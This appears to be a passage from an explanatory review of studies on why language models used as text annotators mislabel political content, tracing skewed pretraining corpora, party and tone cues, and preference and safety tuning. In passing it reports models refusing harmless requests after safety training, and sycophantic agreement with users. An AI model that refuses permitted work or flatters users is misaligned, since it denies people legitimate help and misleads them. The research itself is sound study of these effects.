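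A model that learned the word from such articles would have a very broad concept of populism and would associate it with the political right. Of the 1,353 descriptions that came directly before the word, 36 percent placed it on the right ("right-wing", "far-right") and 5 percent on the left. The nationalist speech about immigration would fit this everyday sense well, even though it contains no attack on an elite.

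But Brown and Mondon don't estimate what share of the 3,996 uses a political scientist would reject. The seven-to-one ratio of right to left doesn't prove misuse either, because many of the parties in the news that year were both right-wing and populist. The Guardian was also a special case, because it had decided to write a lot about populism.

Loose usage can also make a label too rare. Brown and Mondon mainly object that journalists write "populist" where "racist" or "far-right" would be accurate. If models learn that habit, they should over-assign populism and *under*-assign racism to the same texts. The euphemism "hard-right" may have a similar effect. King's College London's *Media misuse of 'hard-right' label risks normalising extremist views, study says* (2026) describes an analysis of 140 articles from seven outlets, which found that journalists often use the term for far-right movements,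 though it has almost no academic basis. A model that learned from those articles might well call such movements extremist too rarely.

Words for extremism and prejudice became more common in the news over the 2010s. Kaufmann and Rozado (2022), in *The increasing frequency of terms denoting political extremism*, counted terms for the far right and the far left in more than 30 million articles from 54 British and American outlets. In The American Conservative, they reported that both kinds of term had become more frequent, and that most mainstream outlets mentioned the far right much more often than the far left. PolitiFact describes a related study of 47 outlets, which found that the use of words such as "racist" and "sexism" rose sharply between 2010 and 2019. One of the study's researchers later said that their use fell in 2021 and 2022. Neither count can show how much of the change came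 from looser usage, from a real increase in extremism or racism, or from more attention to them.

It's also unclear how much of a model's vocabulary comes from the press. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned and widely used collection of web pages. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera are among its 25 largest sources of text, although the largest is Google's patent database. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted pages instead of words and found that the New York Times came first, but with less than 0.05 percent of the total.

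That percentage understates the influence of newspapers on this particular word, because patents and shopping pages rarely mention populism. A better measure would be the press's share of the passages that do. But those passages also include academic work. According to Brown and Mondon, the Web of Science database lists 6,482 publications from the 2010s with "populism" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords, and academic publishers such as Springer are among the largest sources in C4. A model therefore learns from text that uses the word carefully as well as text that uses it loosely, and the prompt may determine which sense it applies.

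### Parties and tone as shortcuts

Even if journalists used every label correctly, a model could still misapply a label by treating something that often appears with it as proof that it applies. The best demonstration is a party-cue experiment that political scientists first ran on people. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed everything that identified the party. They then added a party name at random or left it out, and asked ten coders whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. One statement read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and in another version "We" became "We Greens".

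In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave the same statements and instructions to two OpenAI models and two Llama models. Each model coded every statement five times, once with no party label and once each with the labels of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. The Green label raised the probability of a "positive" code by 45.6 percentage points in the models and by 22 points in people. The labels of the two centrist parties affected the models but had no detectable effect on people.

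Vallejo Vera and Driggers also give a more conservative figure for the models, 13.9 points. The larger estimate is for a statement of typical content. Their coefficients imply that the models would call such a statement positive 14 percent of the time with no label and 60 percent of the time with the Green label. The smaller estimate in effect averages over all the statements, many of which are so clearly positive or negative that no party name could change the code. Only the larger estimate is comparable with the 22 points for people, because both come from the same statistical specification. Even then, part of the gap between models and people may reflect random errors in the people's coding, which shrink the apparent effect of a cue.

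So the party name matters most when the text itself is least informative. This fits the pattern in contested categories, where many texts are borderline. Relying on the party name isn't always a mistake. The Greens tend to favour immigration, and a vague sentence from their manifesto may well mean something more welcoming than the same sentence from the Freedom Party. But a codebook that limits labels to what the statement itself conveys rules this inference out.

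The experiment gives less support to the idea that cues inflate totals. On the conservative estimates, the Green label raised the share of positive codes by 13.9 points and the Social Democratic label raised it by 6.7. The Freedom Party label lowered it by 15.9, and the coefficients imply that the People's Party label lowered it by about 2. These shifts would badly mislead a researcher comparing the parties, but averaged over all four, the labels raised the positive share by less than one point.

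Cues to a speaker's identity can inflate the number of sentences a model labels populist when most of the collection comes from speakers associated with populism. The Trump speeches are an extreme case, because the press has linked his name to populism for a decade. If a model can recognise him from a single sentence, that association could make it more likely to label every sentence in the set populist. An experimenter could test this by attributing the same sentences to someone else.

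Tone can also serve as a cue. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* uses 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 scored each article's tone towards topics such as Donald Trump or healthcare. The study then estimated how much a warmer tone shifted the ideology labels assigned by the experts and by language models. With left scored as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, moving from a fairly cold to a fairly warm tone towards Trump shifted the experts' labels to the right by 0.135, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.255 and Llama's by 0.316. After fine-tuning on human labels, GPT-4o-mini's shift fell to 0.158.

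The interval around the experts' 0.135 just includes zero. Llama's figure may be too high because Llama also supplied the tone scores, and the same misreading of an article could easily affect both its tone score and its ideology label. GPT-4o-mini didn't supply the tone scores, and its effect is still nearly twice the experts'. The study is also observational, since nobody rewrote the articles to change their tone.

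The same study offers some evidence on frequency. Tone had no clear effect for the three topics with the most articles, including elections and politics in general, but it had a clear effect for every labeller on the Democratic Party, which had only 261 articles. The effect depended on how partisan the topic was. The article counts come from the study's own sample, not the pretraining corpus, so they don't rule out an effect of frequency during pretraining. When the study grouped related topics together, both untuned models also connected tone with ideology in coverage of elections and campaigns, where the experts' labels showed no clear connection.

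### When an accurate corpus produces stereotypes

Psychologists have an account of how people can exaggerate a true association, and it may apply to models too. An attribute *a* is representative of group X⁺, compared with group X⁻, when this ratio is high:

R = P(a | X⁺) / P(a | X⁻)

About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. Red hair comes to mind as typically Irish because it is more than five times as common among people of Irish descent as in the world overall, although about nine in ten of them don't have it. Anyone who judges by that ratio will far too often guess that a person of Irish descent has red hair.

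The same thing could happen with populism. Under the codebook for Trump's speeches, 7.4 percent of the sentences are populist. If the figure for a more conventional politician were 1.5 percent, Trump's sentences would be populist about five times as often, but more than 92 percent of them would still be neutral. A model that relied on what distinguishes Trump from other politicians would over-assign the label to his sentences, even if every text in its corpus had used the word correctly.

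Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested six models for this kind of exaggeration. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, on subjects such as health insurance and defence spending. Supporters of each party had given their own positions, and the models had to say where each party stood. The researchers measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

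predicted Republican mean = (1 + γ) × actual Republican mean − γ × actual Democratic mean

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If γ is positive, the prediction places the Republicans too far from the Democrats, by γ times the real distance between them. Suppose that Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5. A γ of 0.44, the average for people who answered the same question, puts the Republicans at 4.94. A γ of 1.66, the average for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini, puts them at 6.16.

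All six models had a higher average γ than people, and the lowest model average was 0.59. But γ varied widely between questions, and on a questionnaire about moral values one model, Llama 3 8B, showed the opposite pattern. Adding a warning about this kind of stereotyping to the prompt lowered a related index of exaggeration on the survey questions in five of the six models, though only slightly in one of the five. The training corpus alone therefore doesn't determine the tendency.

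Jeoung and colleagues asked models where parties stand, not whether a given text is populist or extreme, so they didn't measure over-assignment. But their result fits the party-cue experiment, in which models also relied more heavily than people did on what they had learned about parties. If the exaggeration carries over to labelling, a balanced corpus wouldn't remove it, because real differences between parties would be enough to cause it.

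### Corpora that lean to one side

The largest developers keep their corpora private, so claims about the politics of training data used to involve a lot of guesswork. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) avoided this by studying three families of open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) trained on corpora that don't overlap. They examined about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, four used for pretraining and two for OLMo's later training on instructions and preferences.

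Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, with one of the models as tie-breaker. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data and by 4.5 and 6.3 in the data for later training. Politically aligned documents made up a small share of the pretraining datasets, 5.4 percent on average, but that share was still 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as in the later datasets. Most of the other documents were not about politics.

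Language models assigned these labels, though their reliability at this task is in question. On a test set of news articles, they labeled 14 percent of the neutral ones left- or right-leaning. At that rate, false positives alone would exceed the whole 5.4 percent, so the rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, but how much lower is unclear. The direction of the lean seems more reliable than the percentages. The classifiers missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the true lean larger than measured. A separate count, based on the known politics of the news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets, also showed a left lean.

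Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora's views with the models' views on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, and law and order. They calculated a corpus's stance on a policy as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that another language model identified as supporting or opposing it. To measure the models' stances, they took 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from European voting-advice tools. They phrased each one in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it had trained on, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88.

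The correlation between OLMo's base model and its main pretraining corpus was already 0.92, and it rose to 0.96 after the first stage of tuning. This suggests the models' views largely formed before tuning. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, is the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant.

The correlations are weaker evidence of cause than they seem. Ceron and colleagues themselves call the link associative, not causal. The correlations cover only eight issues, and the corpora agree almost perfectly on them, with an average correlation of 0.96. If Falcon's corpus and OLMo's agree at that level, Falcon's stances must have a correlation of at least 0.71 with OLMo's corpus, which Falcon never saw. Anything else that pushed all models towards the same views would produce much the same correlations.

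Another way to look for a lean is to measure how well a model predicts different parties' texts. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) did this with ten models and texts in 37 languages. One analysis ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were, with scores from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave almost identical results on which parties' speeches in the European Parliament were hardest to predict, which again points to pretraining. But a text can be hard to predict because of its style, and a model that predicts a party's texts poorly won't necessarily label that party "extremist".

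The lean may also be changing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) finds that 58 percent of politically neutral news outlets ask OpenAI's crawler not to collect their pages, compared with 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. If developers respect those requests, newer corpora could contain a smaller share of neutral reporting and a larger share of right-leaning reporting. An explanation based on a left-leaning corpus should then predict different errors in newer models.

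### What happened when researchers changed the corpus

To show that a corpus affects a model, researchers have to change the corpus and hold everything else constant. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this early on with RoBERTa and GPT-2 in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit, filtered out likely hate speech, and continued each model's pretraining on one collection at a time. They then measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire.

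After training on left-wing Reddit posts, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, which runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most of the other shifts were small. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push the models to the extremes.

The second half of the experiment matters more for labelling. Feng and colleagues took the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions, trained all five on the same human-labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, and tested them. Since the versions differed only in the partisan text they were trained on, that text must have caused any systematic differences in the results. Overall performance changed little. On one of the hate-speech sets, F1 ranged from 80.2 for the version trained on right-wing Reddit to 81.8 for the one trained on left-wing Reddit. On misinformation, the right-wing Reddit version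 scored 85.1 and the original 88.4.

The partisan versions differed more in how they handled particular targets of hate speech and sources of misinformation. Those trained on left-wing text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media. Those trained on right-wing text were better at detecting hate speech against white people, and stricter about misinformation from left-leaning media. The gaps were mostly a point or two, and not all of them fit the pattern. For example, the right-wing Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men.

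This is good evidence that pretraining text can change how a model classifies political material. It isn't evidence of over-assignment, because Feng and colleagues report performance scores, not false-positive rates. A lower score for one group could mean more false positives or more missed cases. The models had also been trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, from which a classifier learns roughly how common the label is. A zero-shot model gets no such training, so the same partisan text might affect its labels more.

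### From a skewed corpus to too many labels

None of these studies shows that a skewed corpus makes a model apply a category to too many texts. Evidence that a corpus shifts a model's opinions, or its accuracy on different groups, doesn't establish this. To show it, researchers would have to change how a corpus uses a word like "populism" and then measure the model's false-positive rate for that label. Ceron and colleagues measured opinions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers changed the texts to be coded, not the corpus, and they acknowledge that it's hard to know how far their training-data mechanism operates because developers reveal so little about training.

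People's opinions don't reliably predict how readily they use a label. A coder who despises populists might apply the word widely or reserve it for the worst offenders. Similarly, a model that has learned left-wing views might call our nationalist politician a populist, or might avoid that word because left-wing writers prefer "racist". We can't predict which it will do just from knowing that the corpus leans left.

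A shared skew also doesn't easily explain why models err in opposite directions. If most large corpora resemble one another as closely as the open ones do, most models should make the same kind of mistake. They didn't when rating democracies or labeling extremist videos. Private corpora may differ more than the open ones, but then a skewed web isn't enough to explain the errors, and one also has to say how each company's selection of text differs.

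Defenders of the corpus explanation can reasonably reply to the conflicting results on populism that the corpus may supply a default meaning, which the model applies unless the prompt gives it better guidance. That would explain why models over-assigned populism when given a few lines of definition, but came close to the human scores when Jung and colleagues gave them an adapted version of the coders' training. It would also explain why warnings and fine-tuning reduce the exaggeration of party differences and of tone. But a default that a good prompt can override is hard to distinguish from a simple mismatch between the model's definition and the codebook's.

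The best reason to keep looking at pretraining is still the base model in the Cox's Bazar study, which over-assigned abstract political labels without any chat tuning. The task itself may have caused the excess, though. The model was also Llama 2, and developers have since put far more work into the stages after pretraining.

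## Second explanation: instruction tuning and preference training

After pretraining, developers train almost every model that researchers use for labelling to follow instructions, give answers people like, and refuse harmful requests. This later training could change how readily a model applies labels like "populist" or "extremist" even if it never mentioned populism or extremism. If later training causes the over-assignment, balancing the pretraining corpus won't remove it.

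Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the mathematics of preference training. The tuned model is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. For a yes-or-no label, this comes to

log-odds of yes after tuning = log-odds of yes before tuning + β × (reward for yes − reward for no)

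Log-odds are the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), and β sets how far training can move the model from its starting point. Real training only approximates the formula. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a 30 percent chance for some speech, and the extra reward for "yes" triples its odds. The chance rises to 56 percent, so the speech now gets the label. If the extra reward is the same for every text, it shifts only the criterion for answering "yes".

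Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and the question "Is this speech populist?" can look like a suggestion that it is, so preference training could teach a model to favor "yes". That would inflate any label a prompt puts as a question, pleasant or unpleasant. Safety training would favor "yes" only where a text contains signs of harm, so it should inflate the labels hate speech, racism and extremism, but not democracy.

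Tuning data could also contain too many positive examples. The model in the earlier example correctly classifies 90 percent of the texts that deserve a label and 90 percent of those that don't, and 5 percent of all texts deserve it. If half of its tuning examples carried the label, the model would learn a threshold suited to an even split and label 14 percent of the texts. An equally able coder who knew how rare the label was and tried to minimize errors would label about 3.5 percent. Tuning on too many positive examples would lead the model to over-assign rare labels of every kind.

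Loss of calibration is a weaker candidate. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 60 percent probability are right about 60 percent of the time, and tuning can push probabilities towards 0 or 1. If tuning tripled every log-odds, 0.60 would become 0.77 and 0.10 would become about 0.001. The likelier answer would stay the same, so an analyst who uses only the final labels would see no change. An analyst who adds up the probabilities instead would count more of the labels that were already likely and fewer of the rare ones.

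### Do tuned models lean towards yes?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with the statements they are given. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five tuned models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was valid or void, and a yes-or-no version asked whether it was valid. On the English questions, all five models gave more negative answers in the yes-or-no version. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", 37 percent of the time in the neutral version and answered "no" 63 percent of the time in the yes-or-no version.

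Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but their answers to pairs of opposite questions don't support this. Braun asked the models both whether they agreed with the first option (for example, that a clause was valid) and whether they disagreed with it. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, and so half the time overall. On the English texts, GPT-4o said "yes" 49 percent of the time, but the other four models said it 60 to 65 percent of the time. Those four may have misread "disagree", and Braun tried only one wording per condition. The models may also favor some labels, such as "valid" or "void", regardless of the text, which would distort the neutral baseline. The study therefore doesn't settle whether tuned models say "yes" to please users.

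Evidence of a lean towards "no" is clearer for moral questions. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were biased towards "no". It compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably came from tuning them as chatbots. Cheung told 404 Media that people don't show this yes–no bias. If the paper's conclusion is right, later training changes how readily a model says yes, but usually in the direction that would make labels too rare.

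The newest models complicate this. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the labels separately to distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards the affirmative verdict. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a word bias of −0.70, strongly towards "no", and almost no verdict bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no word bias but a verdict bias of +0.42, which remained when the answers were just "A" and "B".

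A pull towards the affirmative verdict, like Luna's, could inflate labels even when the options are lettered, but it doesn't seem to carry over reliably from moral dilemmas to labelling. Claude Sonnet 5 also clearly favoured the affirmative verdict in Huang's tests (+0.26 and +0.32 in two configurations), yet it was the model that applied the extremism label to too few videos. Agreeableness may explain the excess labels in particular models, but it can't be the general cause when many tuned models lean away from the affirmative verdict.

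### Safety training and labels for harm

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model also learns to react to incidental wording in those requests, and then refuses harmless requests that share it. A model that learned to label text in the same way would treat hostile-sounding words as proof of hate speech, much as Anthropic's Haiku model flagged harmless comments because they contained "you".

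Refusing and labelling are different tasks, though, and safety training could have the opposite effect on labelling. A model that has learned to avoid unpleasant output may hesitate to label someone's tweet "hate speech". Varun Kotte found both reactions in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct.

Kotte had the models label tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The prompts listed the allowed labels, required exactly one, and included no codebook. The table shows the results for the two harm labels under the neutral prompt. The criterion c and all the shares for offensive language are calculated from the audit's error rates and F1 scores.

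| Label | Model | Missed cases | False-positive rate | c | Labelled share | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 0.12 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | −0.95 | 75.2% | 43.0% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | −0.80 | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| Offensive | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.24 | about 10% | about 28% |
| Offensive | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 0.24 | about 31% | about 28% |
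| Offensive | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 0.14 | about 34% | about 28% |

Mistral labeled 60.4 percent of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, about 172 of 285. Zephyr labeled the correct number of tweets as hate speech, but only because it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 non-hateful ones, so a researcher who checked only the total would have overlooked these errors.

The three models are about equally good at telling hateful tweets from the rest. The distance between the two bell curves is 1.2 for Zephyr and 1.4 for the other two. The models differ in their thresholds, and a uniform bonus for one answer would produce a shift in threshold. The hate-speech result is unusually good evidence of a lean, rather than an effect of the label being rare, because 43 percent of these tweets carry the label in the reference.

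The results for offensive language fit less well. Zephyr avoids the label, as Kotte says, and finds barely a quarter of the offensive tweets. Kotte also describes Mistral and Qwen as over-applying harmful labels in general, but on this task both lean slightly towards no. They still apply the label 1.1 to 1.2 times as often as the reference does, because less than a third of the tweets are offensive. A general readiness to flag harm would have shown up on both the hate speech and offensive language tasks. The models may instead define hate speech more broadly than the annotators did.

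### Opposition to abortion, and four prompts

All three models labelled far fewer of the 280 tweets on abortion as against it than the annotators did, and they used the label "none" too often. The annotators marked 16.4 percent of the tweets as in favour and 16.1 percent as neither.

Kotte calls this neutrality bias. One would expect it if raters had rewarded balanced answers on divisive subjects and the models carried that caution over to describing other people's opinions. Such training would make models use neutral labels too often and labels for strong positions too rarely, the reverse of what happened with Trump's sentences. But the models may also have missed opposition that the tweets expressed indirectly. The audit can't separate these two explanations because it covered only one topic and included no base models for comparison.

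Kotte tried three variations of the neutral prompt. The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant that was "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and whose alignment with human values was being evaluated. The depersonalised prompt described it as a deterministic text-classification function. The third prompt let the model reason briefly before answering.

| Label (reference share) | Model | Neutral | Safety | Depersonalised | Reasoning |
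|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Zephyr | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Mistral | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Qwen | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Qwen | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

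Reasoning helped Mistral most, bringing both of its totals about ten points closer to the reference. With reasoning, Zephyr missed 20.2 percent of hateful tweets, down from 31.6 percent. But reasoning moved Qwen's figure for abortion further from the reference, and no prompt brought Mistral's or Qwen's hate-speech total within 20 points of the annotators'. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, since the samples contain only 280 and 500 tweets.

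The safety prompt is the most relevant of the three to this explanation. If safety training made Mistral and Qwen flag too much, a reminder about safety might make them flag more. Instead, all three models flagged slightly less. This result doesn't support the idea that safety training causes over-flagging, but it is weak evidence because a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for training.

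### Are Zephyr and Mistral the same model underneath?

If models that share a base made opposite errors, that would be strong evidence that later training determines the direction of the error. Kotte writes that the three models differ in base family, but only Qwen differs from the other two. Zephyr is built on Mistral-7B, according to its developers' paper, *Zephyr* (2023), and *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025).

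However, Zephyr was tuned from the first release of Mistral's base model (2023), while the Mistral-Instruct in the audit is version 0.3, which Mistral tuned from a later release. Some of the difference in their labels could therefore come from changes to the base model. Testing Mistral's first instruct model on the same tweets would remove most of that doubt, because it shares a base with Zephyr.

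Until someone does, the audit is suggestive. On hate speech, Mistral behaves like Qwen, which has a different developer and training corpus, and quite unlike its relative Zephyr. That is hard to explain if the base model sets the direction of the error. It is less clear which part of the tuning makes the difference. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily preference-optimised, yet it flags the least, so preference training doesn't in itself make a model quick to flag harm. The training recipes are also uncertain. Kotte says that Mistral-Instruct had preference training after instruction tuning, while *Instructed to Bias* (2023) says that what must be an earlier version had only instruction tuning.

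Kotte doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The first version of *Two Wrongs, No Right* had "social-desirability bias" in its subtitle, a term that implies the models give the answers that look good. For the workshop version, Kotte changed this to "opposing measurement failures", which describes the errors without explaining them.

### Political opinions before and after tuning

Researchers have compared the opinions of base and tuned models more often than the political labels they assign. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models eleven political orientation tests, ten times each. On average, the models scored left of centre on every test except the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as moderate. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, which seems to suggest that tuning caused the chat models' leftward lean.

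But on average, 42 percent of those five base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the allowed answers and checked a sample by hand. The GPT-3.5 and manual matches agreed almost perfectly for the chat models, with a kappa of 0.91, but much less for the base models, with a kappa of 0.41.

The base models' scores were also hard to distinguish from those produced by random answers, which land near the centre on these tests. A moderate model and an incoherent one would therefore get the same score. Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive and says that the lean may come from the corpus but only emerge after tuning. Results from the OLMo base model support that suspicion. When Ceron and colleagues questioned it repeatedly, using many phrasings, its stances already followed its corpus closely.

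Rozado also fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, using about 7 million tokens for each, and both shifted in the expected direction. This shows that tuning can create a political lean, though few companies would deliberately tune a model this way.

A political lean can also appear when nobody has put politics into the training data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained base Pythia models of three sizes on four datasets, covering everyday facts, school science, Wikipedia entities and common misconceptions. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12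 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually showed a larger gap.

Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two simple explanations: political content in the training data, and a style shared by false and right-leaning statements, such as more negations. Political content made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and they removed what they found before training. To test for a shared style, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. They found clear signs of one only in the everyday facts, which other language models had written.

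That leaves the base model as a likely source of the lean, since Pythia may have learned in pretraining which political statements resemble accepted facts. The lean could also come from the political statements, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side's more plausible. The reward models favoured the left most strongly on topics such as labour unions and climate, but favoured the right on taxes.

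Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that a small amount of tuning data can shift a model's political views. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose with no mention of parties or politicians. A right-leaning set of answers moved the model's views to the right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, by an average of 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1. A left-leaning set moved them left by 0.168. Fifty answers about workplace policy, of a kind a company might use, moved them left by 0.152.

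A set of 100 answers favouring country music moved the models' political answers to the right, and another set favouring pop, indie and hip-hop moved them to the left, though neither set contained any politics. Graham and colleagues had chosen the genres for their political associations, so the models probably drew on the same associations, which they must have learned earlier.

The size of the shifts varied with the model, the test and the training data. In Google's Gemma 3, the economics sets produced smaller shifts, 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning tuning and to 0.07 after left-leaning tuning. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary chat data roughly halved the left-leaning shift and removed most of the right-leaning one.

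Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, their political answers shifted in much the same way, toward more support for both gun rights and abortion. The models' explanations of their answers were often incoherent. The training may have taught them to give opinions at all, or it may have damaged them slightly.

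Like the corpus studies, these experiments measured models' opinions, not how they assign labels. But they suggest that small, private choices of tuning data could push different companies' models in different directions. That would explain why models differed when they rated democracies and labelled extremist videos, which a skewed corpus explains less well.

### What tuning inherits

Defenders of the corpus explanation can accept most of this and reply that tuning only exposes what the model learned in pretraining. The formula at the start of this section is consistent with this, because the base model's log-odds remain in the sum. A small bonus for "yes" changes a text's label only if the text was already borderline for the base model.

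Reward models provide some direct support. Christian and colleagues compared how ten of them, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, ranked every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the others did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and friendship higher. When the same developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" first. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in this way.

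In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds. They scored every version on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Versions with the same base model had more similar biases than versions with the same instruction data. Grouping the versions by base model scored 0.104 on a measure of how well the groups fit, while grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. On this measure, 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means the groups overlap.

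Both figures are low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the effect of the base model isn't due only to its training text. A second comparison, using Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned, gave the same ordering.

One of the 32 biases shows how the two explanations might fit together, since it emerged clearly only after tuning, but its direction mostly depended on the base model. The bias is people's tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. Neither base model showed much of it, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5 on a scale from −1 to 1. After ordinary tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. With the datasets swapped, most versions kept the direction associated with their base model.

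*Instructed to Bias*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, had reported the first half of this. Mistral's preference for guaranteed outcomes over risky ones rose from 0.03 in the base model to 0.29 after instruction tuning. Agreement with the user seems to develop in a similar way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified two groups of attention heads that contribute to it. Attention heads move information between words, and most of the ones identified were already active in the base model. Tuning left the later group almost unchanged and more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads in the earlier group.

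The audit of tweets fits poorly with this reply. If the base model determined the direction of the errors, Zephyr and Mistral should have erred in the same direction on hate speech, and Qwen might have differed. But cognitive biases and hate-speech labels are different kinds of behaviour, and developers' choices may matter most for safety-related labels, since safety is a large part of what they train for.

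### Base and tuned versions on the same classification tasks

The most useful comparison would give a base model and its tuned version the same texts and count the labels each assigns. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) came close to this, testing five such pairs from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It used two measures of label bias. The first is the spread in accuracy between labels, divided by the overall accuracy. It is high when a model does well on texts whose correct label is "no" and badly on texts whose correct label is "yes". The second is the distance between the model's average probabilities and an even split, after weighting every true label equally. A model that gives "yes" an average probability of 70 percent on a yes-or-no task would score 0.20.

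Tuning reduced the spread in accuracy across labels, but it often moved the models' average label probabilities further from even. With few or no examples in the prompt, the spread was around 0.9 for base models and lower, though still at least 0.6, for tuned ones. The tuned models therefore neglected particular labels less, even though they had become more confident about some labels than others. The explanation predicts this loss of calibration, but it also predicts worse labels as a result, and those did not appear.

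Reif and Schwartz don't report which labels the models favoured, so their scores can't show whether tuning made "yes" more common. The tuned Llama 2 models had probably also seen some of the test tasks during training, which would make them look better than they are.

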